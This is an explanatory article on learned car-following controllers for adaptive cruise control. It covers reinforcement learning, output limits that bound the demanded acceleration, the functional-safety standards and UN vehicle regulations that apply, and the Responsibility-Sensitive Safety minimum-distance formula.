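# Neural network controllers for vehicle following, and output limits that keep them safe

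## Car following and what a neural network controller changes

Adaptive cruise control is a driver assistance system that automatically adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. Ordinary cruise control only holds a speed the driver has chosen. Carmakers began selling the adaptive kind in the 1990s. The first versions could reduce the throttle and shift to a lower gear but not brake. Many current ones can brake to a standstill and follow traffic through a jam. Radar, a laser scanner or cameras measure the distance to the vehicle ahead and how fast it is changing.

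The system holds a set speed in cruise mode and a distance to the vehicle ahead in following mode. The performance standard for these systems, *Intelligent transport systems* (2018) from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), requires the system to switch modes automatically and give priority to the lower of the two resulting speeds. If a driver sets 130 km/h and comes up behind a truck doing 90 km/h, the car follows at 90 km/h and speeds up again once the truck has left the lane.

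The ego vehicle is the car being controlled, and the lead vehicle is the car directly ahead of it. The following controller is the software that controls the ego vehicle in following mode. Some papers call it a follow object controller.

### The following task

*Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks* (Brosowsky, Dünkel and colleagues, 2020) lists four common inputs to a following controller: the distance to the lead vehicle, its relative speed, its relative acceleration, and the ego vehicle's speed. "Relative" means lead minus ego, so a negative relative speed means that the distance is shrinking. The controller's only output is the demanded acceleration, which is positive for speeding up and negative for braking. A lower-level controller then turns this demand into throttle and brake commands. *Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems*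 (2026) describes the same two-layer structure. The controller in Brosowsky's doctoral thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Constrained Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Environments*, also takes the ego vehicle's acceleration as an input and recomputes the demand every 0.1 s, in which time a car at 30 m/s (108 km/h) travels 3 m.

Engineers usually state the target distance as a time gap, which is the distance to the lead vehicle divided by the ego vehicle's speed. Brosowsky's thesis uses a time gap of 2 s, so the target distance is 60 m at 30 m/s and 30 m at 15 m/s. This rule alone would give a target distance of zero at standstill, so below 3.33 m/s Brosowsky adds an offset that grows linearly to 3.2 m as the car stops.

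ISO allows no selectable time gap under 0.8 s, which is 24 m at 30 m/s, and requires at least one setting between 1.5 s and 2.2 s for speeds above 8 m/s. The actual distance may drop below the minimum for a while, provided the system then restores it. (A fourth edition of ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* is in draft and will replace the 2018 text.)

A time gap is a poor measure of danger because it leaves out the speed of the lead vehicle. A car travelling at 30 m/s, 60 m behind another car, has a time gap of 2 s whether the lead car is also travelling at 30 m/s or has stopped. If the lead car has stopped, the following car is about to crash, because it needs 64 m to stop even if it immediately brakes at 7 m/s².

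Nor does the car brake from the first instant. Brosowsky models the delay between demand and motion as a first-order lag, in which the actual acceleration a moves towards the demanded value at a rate proportional to the remaining difference:

da/dt = (a_demanded − a) / τ

The time constant τ is 0.7 s for positive demands and 0.3 s for braking. After one time constant, the car has made about 63% of the demanded change in acceleration. If the controller demands −5 m/s² while the car is cruising at a steady speed, the car is slowing at about 3.2 m/s² after 0.3 s and about 4.8 m/s² after 0.9 s. From then on, it is roughly 1.5 m/s faster than a car whose brakes had responded at once. If the car had been accelerating at 2 m/s² when the demand changed, it would have kept gaining speed for another 0.1 s, so the safety of a command depends partly on the car's current acceleration. These time constants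 are simulator settings, and a real drivetrain has gear changes and dead times that the equation leaves out.

### Who is watching the road

A bad command matters more when nobody is there to correct it. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Adaptive cruise control on its own is Level 1. The system controls speed, while the driver steers, watches the traffic and intervenes when necessary. Level 2 adds automatic steering, but the driver must still supervise. At Level 3, the system performs the entire driving task within its operational design domain, meaning the road, weather and traffic conditions it was built for. The person in the driver's seat doesn't have to supervise but must take over when the system requests it. Level 4 needs no human fallback within its domain,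 and Level 5 has no domain restrictions.

In this scheme, the system's design determines the person's role, regardless of what the person actually does. A driver who stops looking at the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. This matters because ISO does not require these systems to react to stationary or very slow objects, so an inattentive driver may approach a stopped car that the system was not built to brake for.

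Much of the industry still builds systems that a driver must supervise. Brosowsky reports that by 2022 Mercedes-Benz had approval in Germany for a Level 3 system, but only on highways, up to 60 km/h, and with a driver able to take over within 10 s. Manufacturers accept liability for collisions at Level 3, and Brosowsky gives this as the reason many of them keep extending Level 2 systems instead. Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that Mercedes-Benz's newer MB.Drive Assist Pro, a point-to-point system that starts in selected Californian cities in December 2026, is also driver assistance.

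The same following controller could be used in cars with or without a supervising driver. A supervising driver might catch a missing brake command, although a 2 s gap leaves little time to notice it. From Level 3 upwards, nobody is responsible for catching it.

### Controllers designed by hand

The classical approach is to write down an equation for the acceleration. Shang and Wang (2026), in *A unified dynamical modeling framework for cruise control and adaptive cruise control*, model cruise mode as a demand proportional to the difference between the desired and the actual speed. For following mode they use

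acceleration = k₁ (d − T·v − η) + k₂ (v_lead − v)

where d is the distance, T the desired time gap, v the ego vehicle's speed, v_lead the lead vehicle's speed and η the distance to keep at standstill. The first term corrects the distance and the second corrects the closing speed. Take k₁ = 0.1, k₂ = 0.5 and η = 0, purely as an illustration. A car at 30 m/s with a 2 s target, 50 m behind a lead vehicle doing 28 m/s, gets 0.1 × (50 − 60) + 0.5 × (28 − 30) = −2 m/s², a moderate braking command. PID controllers, also common, respond to the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change, each with its own gain.

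An engineer can read and analyse such an equation, but the controllers in production cars are harder to judge because they are proprietary, and researchers have to infer their logic from driving data. Hand-designed controllers can still behave poorly. Shang and Wang cite field experiments in which cars with commercial controllers kept larger time gaps than human drivers typically do and amplified small speed changes down a line of vehicles.

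A more elaborate method, model predictive control, uses a model of the car and the traffic to predict the effects of different sequences of future commands. At every time step, the controller scores each sequence, searches for the best one, and applies only its first command. It repeats the process a tenth of a second later with new measurements. Designers can add requirements such as a minimum distance as constraints on the search. The computation this requires limits how detailed the model can be and how far ahead it can look. Uncertainty about other drivers is also difficult to handle. Brosowsky gives the example of a 2021 design by Lin and colleagues that assumed the lead vehicle would continue at constant speed.

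Brosowsky and colleagues argue for learning the task because each improvement to a hand-built following controller tends to add another special case and more parameters, until tuning them all becomes tedious. In *Learn2Drive*, Liu, Halder and Wang (2025) instead use a neural network so that the car can trade its own energy use against the flow of the surrounding traffic, and change its acceleration as the balance between the two changes. Neither argument shows that a learned controller follows better than a carefully tuned conventional one, and the four controllers that Brosowsky trained and compared in the thesis were all neural networks.

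### Learning to follow

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, and the results feed the next layer. A network for car following can be small because it takes in only the handful of measurements and outputs one demanded acceleration. In machine learning terms, the measurements describe a state, the demanded acceleration is an action, and the function from states to actions is a policy.

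Training means adjusting the network's weights. Reinforcement learning doesn't require engineers to supply examples with correct answers, as supervised learning does. The policy drives in a simulator, which returns the next state and a reward after each step. The reward is a number that scores how well the policy is driving. For a following controller, it might fall when the time gap is off target or the acceleration is harsh. The training algorithm searches for weights that maximize the total reward over time, counting later rewards somewhat less than immediate ones.

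Brosowsky used an algorithm called TD3, which trains two kinds of network together: the actor, which is the policy, and the critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given action in a given state. Training shifts the actor's weights in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. The gradient gives that direction, as it is the rate at which the estimate changes with each weight. The actor learns nothing from an example where the gradient is zero.

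Subtracting a large penalty from the reward whenever the car crashes or drives too close encourages safe driving but does not guarantee it, as Brosowsky points out. The algorithm maximises an expected value, and a penalty of 1,000 for an event with a probability of one in a million lowers that value by only 0.001, which a slight gain in comfort can outweigh. A larger penalty gives crashes more weight, but may produce a controller that brakes too readily and follows badly. The optimisation can also include "no crashes" as a formal condition, but the algorithm then has to estimate from a finite number of simulated drives whether a policy meets it. These estimates are imprecise, so violations still occur.

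### What a good average can hide

Brosowsky and colleagues accept that neural networks tend to be accurate on average on new data, but they are concerned about unforeseen behaviour in rare cases, which barely affects the average. Suppose a network is tested on a million traffic situations. In all but one, its commanded acceleration is off by 0.1 m/s². In the last, it commands +2 m/s² when the right command was −6 m/s². That failure raises the mean error from 0.1 to only about 0.100008 m/s².

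In that example the test set contained the bad state, so an engineer who looked at the worst error as well as the mean would find it. Often the test set will not contain the bad state, because the inputs are continuous and a finite test set cannot cover the infinitely many possible states. Even a coarse grid with 100 values for each of four inputs has 100 million points, and testing them all would not show for certain what the network does between them.

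A single wrong command lasting 0.1 s would do little harm, because the car responds slowly. It is more dangerous for the network to err across a region of neighbouring states, because a car passing through it gets one wrong command after another. One second of +2 m/s² in place of −6 leaves the car 8 m/s too fast, ignoring the lag. The controller also influences which states the car reaches, so a network that follows a little closer than the drivers in the test data will end up in situations those data barely cover.

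An engineer who finds a fault in a conventional program can usually trace it to a line or a parameter. A neural network's weights don't by default show what caused a fault, and Brosowsky warns that retraining to remove one fault may cause unintended behaviour elsewhere. Some methods can prove properties of a trained network over whole regions of inputs. Brosowsky and colleagues instead propose restricting the network's outputs, without explaining its inner workings.

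At every time step, a simpler, conventional calculation uses the measured distance and speeds to set a safe interval, the range of accelerations the network may demand, from a lower bound c_min to an upper bound c_max. With plenty of room ahead, the interval might run from −3.5 to +2 m/s², and the learned policy alone determines comfort and accuracy within it. When the ego vehicle is closing in fast, the upper bound might fall to −2 m/s², so the network can still vary how hard the car brakes but must brake. Either a final network layer with no learned weights, called the guard layer, or separate software after the network can enforce the interval.

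If the interval is right, the network's mistakes reduce comfort or accuracy but do not cause a rear-end collision, however unusual the state. Brosowsky concedes that the interval is stricter than necessary, since it also rules out some ways of driving that would never have led to a crash. The safety argument now depends on how the interval is calculated, including the measurements used and the assumptions about how hard the lead vehicle may brake and how soon the ego vehicle can respond. If the sensor reports 60 m when the true distance is 40 m, the network can stay inside the interval at every step and still hit the car in front.

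## The safety requirements that apply to a learned controller

A following controller affects the car only through the demanded acceleration, so its errors can cause harm in only a few ways. The controller can demand too little braking while the gap is closing, speed up when the car should hold or lose speed, or brake hard for no reason and endanger the traffic behind. Safety engineers list these hazards, rate each one, and turn them into testable requirements. International standards describe this process, and vehicle regulations determine what a manufacturer must demonstrate before selling the car.

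### Three hazards of one command

Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s, 60 m apart, when the lead vehicle starts braking at 5 m/s² and the network wrongly keeps commanding zero acceleration. After 4.9 s the ego vehicle hits the lead vehicle at a closing speed of 24.5 m/s (88 km/h). If the cars have equal mass, the crash changes the speed of each by roughly 44 km/h, which can kill the occupants. To avoid the crash, a driver who takes over and brakes at 7 m/s² must start braking within about 2.9 s of the lead vehicle doing so.

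Unwanted acceleration usually leaves more time to react. Suppose a car is following a truck at 20 m/s with a gap of 40 m and a set speed of 130 km/h, and the network demands +2 m/s² when it should demand zero. The car would hit the truck after 6.3 s at a closing speed of 12.6 m/s (46 km/h). The driver can prevent the crash by starting to brake at 7 m/s² within the first 5.6 s.

Unneeded braking can cause a rear-end collision. Suppose another car follows the ego vehicle at 30 m/s with a gap of 30 m, and the network suddenly commands −8 m/s² on an open road. If the driver behind takes 1.5 s to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², that car hits the ego vehicle at a closing speed of about 49 km/h. If the network had commanded −3.5 m/s² instead, the gap would have shrunk by only about 8 m.

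These calculations ignore the lag of the brakes and the drivetrain.

### Rating the hazards

ISO's *Road vehicles – Functional safety* (2018), usually called ISO 26262, contains the industry's standard method for rating hazards. The 2018 text is the second edition, and ISO is preparing a third. Engineers combine each hazard with a driving situation and give the combination three scores:

- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) through S1 (light or moderate) and S2 (severe, survival probable) to S3 (survival uncertain, or fatal).
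- Exposure describes how common the situation is. E4 covers situations that make up more than a tenth of driving time or arise on almost every drive. E3 covers those that arise about once a month or more, and E1 those that most drivers meet less than once a year.
- Controllability describes how many people could still avoid the harm. C1 means at least 99% of drivers, C2 at least 90%, and C3 fewer than that.

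The scores determine an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). The standard lists the levels in a table, but adding the three scores gives the same result. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

The ratings below are an illustration. A manufacturer has to justify its own with crash statistics, traffic data and driver studies.

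| Hazard | Situation | Severity | Exposure | Controllability and level with a supervising driver | Controllability and level without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little braking | Lead vehicle brakes hard on a motorway | S3 | E3 | C2, ASIL B | C3, ASIL C |
| Unwanted acceleration | Following a slower vehicle | S2 | E4 | C1, ASIL A | C3, ASIL C |
| Unneeded hard braking | Motorway, another car 1 s behind | S2 | E4 | C3, ASIL C | C3, ASIL C |

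Removing the supervising driver raises the ASIL for too little braking and for unwanted acceleration, but not for unneeded hard braking, because the driver of the car behind has to prevent that crash. With a supervising driver, unneeded braking therefore gets the highest rating of the three, even though it might look cautious. That rating depends on judgement. An engineer who thinks a car is 1 s behind monthly rather than daily would choose exposure class E3 and arrive at ASIL B.

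ISO 26262 requires engineers to make these ratings as if the system had no safety mechanisms of its own, so a limiter does not lower the rating. The rating determines how rigorously the manufacturer must develop whatever prevents the hazard, which may well be the limiter.

### From hazards to limits on the command

To prevent too little braking, the commanded acceleration must not exceed c_max, the upper end of the safe interval. In each situation, c_max is the highest acceleration from which the ego vehicle can still avoid hitting the lead vehicle by braking later.

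The same bound also prevents unwanted acceleration from causing a collision, provided that the calculation looks far enough ahead. If the network speeds up towards a truck for no reason, c_max falls and makes the car brake before the gap becomes too small. A separate limit on how quickly the command may change can make this braking less uncomfortable.

A lower bound, c_min, is meant to prevent unneeded hard braking. It can't be a single fixed number, because a car that may never brake harder than 3.5 m/s² will sometimes hit the car in front. In that situation c_max falls below c_min and no command satisfies both, so the designers have to decide in advance which bound to override. They can relax the lower bound or pass control to a separate emergency braking system.

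UN vehicle regulations already contain a dividing line of this kind. Two regulations from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) on automated lane keeping and *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) on driver assistance, treat a collision as imminent when a braking demand below 5 m/s² can no longer avoid it. ISO's standard for adaptive cruise control has its own numerical limit on deceleration, which is used to calculate the safe interval.

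The duration of a wrong command matters as well as its size. Under ISO 26262, engineers estimate how long a fault can last before it can cause harm. Braking at 8 m/s² for half a second slows the car by 4 m/s, which the driver 30 m behind can cope with, but braking that hard for several seconds causes the crash described above. A mechanism that detects and removes a wrong command within a few tenths of a second may therefore be good enough, and the requirement should state the permitted time.

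### What ISO 26262 requires of a network

Functional safety is safety from hazards caused by faults in electronics and software. Some of these faults are random hardware failures. For example, a cosmic ray or a failing chip might flip one bit of a stored weight, and in the usual 32-bit format a single flip can turn a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. ISO 26262 sets target rates for dangerous hardware failures of fewer than one per 100 million hours at ASIL D and one per 10 million hours at ASIL C. This part of the standard fits learned components well, because engineers can protect a network's weights like any other data, with error-correcting memory, checksums and repeated calculation.

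Software errors are harder to handle because nobody can predict their rate from the parts. The standard instead prescribes how to develop the software, with stricter methods at higher levels. Engineers write down what each piece must do, trace every requirement to the design and the code, review the code, and test it against the requirements. They also measure how much of the code the tests exercise.

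A learned controller fits this scheme badly from the first step, because nobody has written down the correct acceleration for each situation. The reward used in reinforcement learning sets a trade-off between comfort and distance but does not define which outputs are wrong. Tracing also fails, because no particular weight implements a particular requirement. A network with five inputs, two layers of 256 units and one output has 67,585 parameters, and a reviewer who read them all would learn almost nothing about how the car follows the vehicle ahead.

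Measures of code coverage make the testing of a neural network look more thorough than it is. The program that runs the network is a short series of multiplications and additions, and practically every line runs for every input, so one test can execute all the code. Engineers can set a stricter requirement, such as switching each of the 512 hidden units both on and off, but a modest set of tests may meet it while covering very few of the possible combinations of on and off units.

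The calculation of the safe interval has none of these problems, because it is a formula with a stated purpose that engineers can specify, review and test in the conventional way. This is a large part of the appeal of limiting a network's output. Whether the network can then carry a lower integrity level depends on how well it is separated from the calculation.

### When nothing is broken

Even if the memory is intact and the program runs exactly as written, a network can still command +2 m/s² behind a braking car because it was never trained to do otherwise. ISO's *Road vehicles – Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), or ISO 21448, covers hazards like this, where no part has failed but the specification has gaps or the function does not perform well enough. It also covers a radar that misses a motorcycle, and misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably have foreseen, such as a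 driver who stops watching the road.

ISO 21448 calls the circumstances that bring out such a weakness triggering conditions. One example is a bend that hides the lead vehicle from the radar. Another might be an unusual combination of distance, speed and acceleration at which the network extrapolates badly.

The standard divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Steady following on a dry motorway is known and not hazardous. A lead vehicle that changes lane and reveals a stopped car is known and hazardous, so engineers can test for it. Unknown hazardous scenarios are the most difficult, because developers can't write tests for cases they haven't thought of. Unknown but harmless scenarios need no action. Developers have to find as many unknown hazards as they reasonably can, reduce the risk from the known ones, and argue that the remaining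 risk meets a criterion they set beforehand.

For a network with a few continuous inputs, the unknown hazardous scenarios include any range of inputs where the network has learned the wrong response. A correct safe interval protects against these errors even if nobody has found them, but it does not protect against sensor errors, such as a radar failing to detect a motorcycle.

An informative annex, which gives guidance rather than requirements, addresses machine learning. It treats the training process and its data as possible sources of unsafe behaviour. Training data may leave out rare conditions, have wrong labels or contain accidental correlations that the network learns. This advice suits a camera system trained on a fixed set of images better than a following controller trained by reinforcement learning, whose data are only as accurate as the simulated brakes, sensors and drivers.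 An engineer applying the annex to such a controller would have to examine the simulator as closely as a data set.

### A specification for AI in road vehicles

ISO published *Road vehicles – Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800) in December 2024 to fill the gap between ISO 26262, which covers faults, and ISO 21448, which covers insufficient performance. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full standard. It builds on both standards and describes a safety life cycle for the learned component. Developers derive the component's requirements from the hazards of the whole vehicle, define the inputs it must handle, manage its data, analyse how it can fail, test it, and monitor it in use. They then use the evidence to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

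The specification leaves the metrics and thresholds to the manufacturer, and choosing them is most of the difficulty. "The car must not hit the vehicle ahead" is a requirement on a vehicle. To derive a requirement on a network without an output limiter, engineers would have to choose a tolerable rate of wrong commands. A controller that updates every 0.1 s issues 36,000 commands an hour, so an error rate of one in a million means a wrong command about every 28 hours of driving. Most of those errors would be harmless if they occurred singly, but errors that share a cause come in runs, and a rate per command doesn't capture that. With a limiter, engineers can instead require the command to stay between c_min and c_max for every input in the declared range. One counterexample in testing would show that the controller violates this requirement, and a mathematical argument may be able to prove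 that the controller meets it.

None of the three documents is binding by itself. A manufacturer may follow them by choice, to meet the terms of a customer's contract, or to persuade an approval authority.

### The law for supervised driving

In Europe, Japan and many other countries, a manufacturer needs an authority's approval for each type of vehicle before selling it. UNECE's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations writes common rules under a 1958 agreement. Countries that apply a regulation accept one another's approvals under it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

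Regulation 171 has been in force since 22 September 2024 and applies to what UNECE calls driver control assistance systems. These provide sustained assistance with both steering and speed, which corresponds to SAE Level 2. Adaptive cruise control sold without steering assistance does not meet that definition. The same following controller falls under the regulation once the car combines it with automatic steering, even when only one of the two is active.

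The driver remains responsible throughout, and the regulation deals at length with the risk that drivers forget this. Drivers trust a better system more and may watch the road less. The car must therefore check for hands on the wheel, eyes on the road or both, warn a driver who has disengaged, and come to a stop if the driver doesn't respond. UNECE concedes that such monitoring cannot directly detect a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else. A hazard rating is therefore less reliable if it assumes that a supervising driver will notice a missing brake command within 2.9 s.

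The regulation's wording distinguishes duties by how an authority can check them. "The system shall" marks a duty that must always be met, including in every relevant test. "Shall aim to" allows that success may not always be possible or appropriate. "Shall be designed to" marks a duty that is hard to verify from performance and easier to verify from the design, for instance by analysing the control strategy. This last type is difficult to check for a network without an output limiter, because the network's control strategy is spread over its weights, whereas a limiter gives the assessor a strategy that can be read directly.

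Approval under Regulation 171 depends on an audit of the manufacturer's documentation, physical tests on tracks and public roads, and the manufacturer's monitoring of cars in use. The regulation also has an annex on judging the credibility of virtual tests, which matters for a controller that learned to drive in a simulator. An identification number links the approval to the relevant software, so a manufacturer that retrains the network has to consider whether the approval still applies. Amendments to the regulation became binding on 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025). A draft act from the European Commission proposed adding Regulation 171 to the list of rules in the EU's general safety legislation for vehicles.

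### The law for automated lane keeping

Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves within a lane while the driver does something else but remains available to take over. It entered into force on 22 January 2021, and the United Nations (2020) lists 57 parties to it. The original text allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. The version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic.

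Its general duties are stricter than those for assistance systems. The system must manage every situation, including failures, and must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". UNECE also requires it to anticipate other road users and to keep its longitudinal behaviour stable and gentle.

The rules for following are more concrete. In the original text, which the legal database Lexploria reproduces, the minimum following distance is

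d_min = v · t_front

where v is the car's present speed and t_front is a minimum time gap that rises with speed. It is 1.0 s at 7.2 km/h and 1.6 s at 60 km/h, which gives 26.7 m. If another driver cuts in or the lead vehicle slows, the system may fall below the minimum for a time. It must then restore the distance at the next opportunity "without any harsh braking", unless the situation calls for an emergency manoeuvre. This one rule addresses both following too closely and braking too hard.

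As a time gap takes no account of the lead vehicle's speed, the regulation adds duties to avoid specific collisions. The car must not hit a lead vehicle that brakes as hard as it can, unless that vehicle has just cut in and taken away the required distance. For cut-ins, the original text requires the system to avoid a collision when the time to collision at the moment of intrusion exceeds

v_rel / (2 · 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

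where v_rel is the closing speed. (The other car's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 s.) The formula describes a car that brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.35 s. At a closing speed of 10 m/s the threshold is 1.18 s, so the system must avoid the crash if the gap is more than about 11.8 m. A learned controller has to meet this requirement in the physical car, with its actual brake lag.

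### The global rules adopted in June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum adopted rules for automated driving systems in general, including driverless cars. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* notes that the rules do not cover assisted driving. A following controller in a Level 2 car therefore remains subject to Regulation 171, however capable it is.

The rules come as two instruments, because countries belong to different agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 is for type approval under the agreement of 1958. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries in a separate agreement of 1998, the United States among them. As NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains, each of those countries is expected to start a process to bring some or all of the text into its own law, and must give notice if it decides that it cannot.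 (NHTSA is the US road safety regulator.)

As of December 2026, the type-approval regulation is still a draft. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July 2026 and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of the parties object, the regulation will be adopted and enter into force when that period ends, on about 30 January 2027. Several accounts of the vote expected the rules to take effect within about a month, which was wrong for this regulation.

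The proposed UN Regulation on automated driving systems will cover cars, buses and trucks, and some light vehicles. A Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems: Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026), which collects reports from the UNECE sessions. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

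UN News, in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), summarises the manufacturer's main duties:

- It must run an audited safety management system that covers the whole life of the automated driving system.
- Its test environments, including virtual ones, must meet criteria for credibility.
- It must monitor how the vehicles perform after release, and report on it.
- The vehicles must store safety-relevant data. A change proposed in May 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises, specified images from 7 s before to 7 s after the event that triggers a recording.

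The system must also drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. That benchmark is vague for a following controller, since careful people differ in how much distance they keep. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) describes guidance the United Kingdom proposed in May 2026, which would have manufacturers explain how they apply the benchmark. They could compare the system with a modelled reference driver or judge its behaviour directly. Regulation 157 already contains such a model, which starts braking 0.75 s after perceiving a risk and brakes at up to 7.6 m/s². Engineers can use simulation to check whether a following controller meets the standard of avoiding every crash this modelled driver would avoid.

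GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UNECE group responsible for the rules has asked for permission to draft at least two rounds of amendments, with the final drafts due by January 2029.

The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, when the European Commission issued *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, so it doesn't have to wait for the UN regulation. A 2026 EU amendment counts the small braking and acceleration adjustments that maintain "proper vehicle separation" among the system's operational functions, which closely describes what a following controller does.

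### How the EU AI Act reaches vehicles

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 general law on artificial intelligence, sets duties for systems it classes as high-risk. It groups motor vehicles with other products that already have their own approval regimes. A learned component can still count as high-risk if it is a safety component of such a product, but almost none of the Act's duties apply to it directly.

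The Act instead amends the vehicle laws. It amends Article 11 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), which covers automated vehicles. When the Commission writes detailed rules under that article for AI systems that are safety components, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. These cover risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. The Act similarly amends the general law on type approval, which also covers cars with driver assistance.

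The duties therefore bind carmakers only as the Commission writes them into vehicle rules. The phrase "taking into account" gives the Commission considerable freedom, and much of what the duties cover overlaps with the audits, records and monitoring that the UN rules already require. Today, a manufacturer of a learned following controller has to satisfy a vehicle approval authority but does not go through a separate AI Act assessment.

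### Requirements that engineers can test

Neither the standards nor the regulations contain a ready-made specification for a learned vehicle-following controller. The requirements below draw on the hazards and rules above, and an engineer could show by test or proof whether a controller meets each one. The manufacturer has to supply the missing numbers.

1. For every combination of inputs in the declared range, the final command lies between c_min and c_max at every time step.
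2. When no command can satisfy both bounds, the car follows a stated rule of priority, or emergency braking takes over within a stated time.
3. The controller never brakes harder than its normal limit unless the calculation shows that weaker braking would lead to a collision. Tests include an empty road, overhead signs and vehicles in the next lane.
4. In the complete car, with real sensors and brake lag, the controller avoids a lead vehicle that brakes fully from any permitted following distance, and avoids cut-ins above the regulatory threshold.
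5. After a cut-in that leaves room to recover, the controller restores the minimum distance without harsh braking.
6. When the lead vehicle's speed varies, the ego vehicle's speed varies no more than that. UNECE calls the opposite string instability, and it can turn a small slowdown into hard braking further back.
7. If a measurement is missing, too old or outside the declared range, the car stops using the network's command and switches to a defined fallback within a stated time.
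8. The driver, where there is one, can override the controller at any moment.
9. The car records the inputs, the safe interval, the network's command and the software version around each safety-relevant event, and the manufacturer repeats the tests above after any retraining.

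## Calculating the range of safe accelerations

A limiter needs values for c_min and c_max at every time step. The first step in calculating the upper bound, c_max, is to find the shortest following distance at which the ego vehicle can still stop in time if the lead vehicle suddenly brakes as hard as it can.

### The RSS minimum distance

A well-known answer comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of careful driving. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye based it on the legal duty of care in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They interpret this duty to mean that a driver must allow for reasonable mistakes by other people, but not for everything physically possible, since nobody could drive in traffic that way. The first of the model's five rules is not to hit anyone from behind.

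For two cars in the same lane, RSS assumes this worst case:

1. The lead vehicle brakes at b_lead until it stops.
2. The ego vehicle accelerates at a_acc throughout its response time ρ, the time it needs before its braking takes effect.
3. The ego vehicle then brakes at b_ego, which is less than b_lead, until it stops.

The RSS minimum distance is the ego vehicle's stopping distance minus the lead vehicle's:

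d_RSS = v·ρ + ½·a_acc·ρ² + (v + a_acc·ρ)² / (2·b_ego) − v_lead² / (2·b_lead)

The first two terms give the distance covered during the response time, the third gives the ego vehicle's braking distance, and the last gives the lead vehicle's. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Brosowsky sets b_lead to 8 m/s², ρ to 0.5 s, b_ego to 7 m/s² and a_acc to 3 m/s², as a compromise between safety and practical distances. If both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, the ego vehicle covers 15.375 m during the response time and speeds up to 31.5 m/s. It then needs another 70.875 m to stop, which makes 86.25 m in total. The lead vehicle stops in 56.25 m, so the minimum distance is 30 m, a time gap of 1 s. Of this distance, about 22 m is due to the response time and the speed gained during it, and about 8 m to the ego vehicle's weaker braking.

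The formula compares only the points where the cars stop, so it ensures safety only if they can't collide earlier. If the ego vehicle is faster at the start, it stays faster because it brakes less hard, so the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped. If it is slower at the start, the gap grows at first, then shrinks once the lead vehicle becomes slower. In both cases the gap is smallest at the beginning or the end.

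This reasoning fails if the ego vehicle brakes harder than the lead vehicle. For example, if we ignore the response time, an ego vehicle braking at 9 m/s² from 30 m/s and a lead vehicle braking at 4 m/s² from 20 m/s both need 50 m to stop, so the formula gives a minimum distance of zero. But the ego vehicle starts out 10 m/s faster and needs an initial gap of 10 m to avoid hitting the lead vehicle before they stop. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a higher b_ego for automated cars, which can brake more effectively than a typical human driver. With this formula, b_ego must still stay below b_lead.

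The choice of b_lead is also a compromise. An infinite value would treat every lead vehicle as already stationary, and the minimum distance at 30 m/s would be 86.25 m, or 2.9 s, which is too long for traffic to flow normally. A low value allows shorter gaps, but the guarantee no longer holds if a lead vehicle brakes harder than assumed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these parameters, because they determine what every driver, human or automated, may assume about the others. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) still uses the formula.

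### What the car must do below the minimum

In RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than the minimum distance, and the ego vehicle must then make a "proper response". During the response time, its acceleration must not exceed a_acc. After that, it must brake at b_ego or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it stops, it must not set off while the gap is too small.

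This provably prevents rear-end collisions. A gap that starts out safe can't reach zero without first falling to the minimum distance. The minimum distance is defined so that the proper response, begun at that moment, avoids a crash even if the lead vehicle brakes fully. The ego vehicle then either stops without touching the lead vehicle or regains a safe gap, and the same argument applies from there. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies this result for cars travelling in the same direction.

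The method also handles several vehicles, for instance a lead vehicle and another car moving in from the next lane. The controller calculates a limit for each one separately and applies the lowest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this works only because the rules never require a car to speed up for a vehicle behind it. If they did, the car could have to accelerate for one vehicle and brake for another at the same time.

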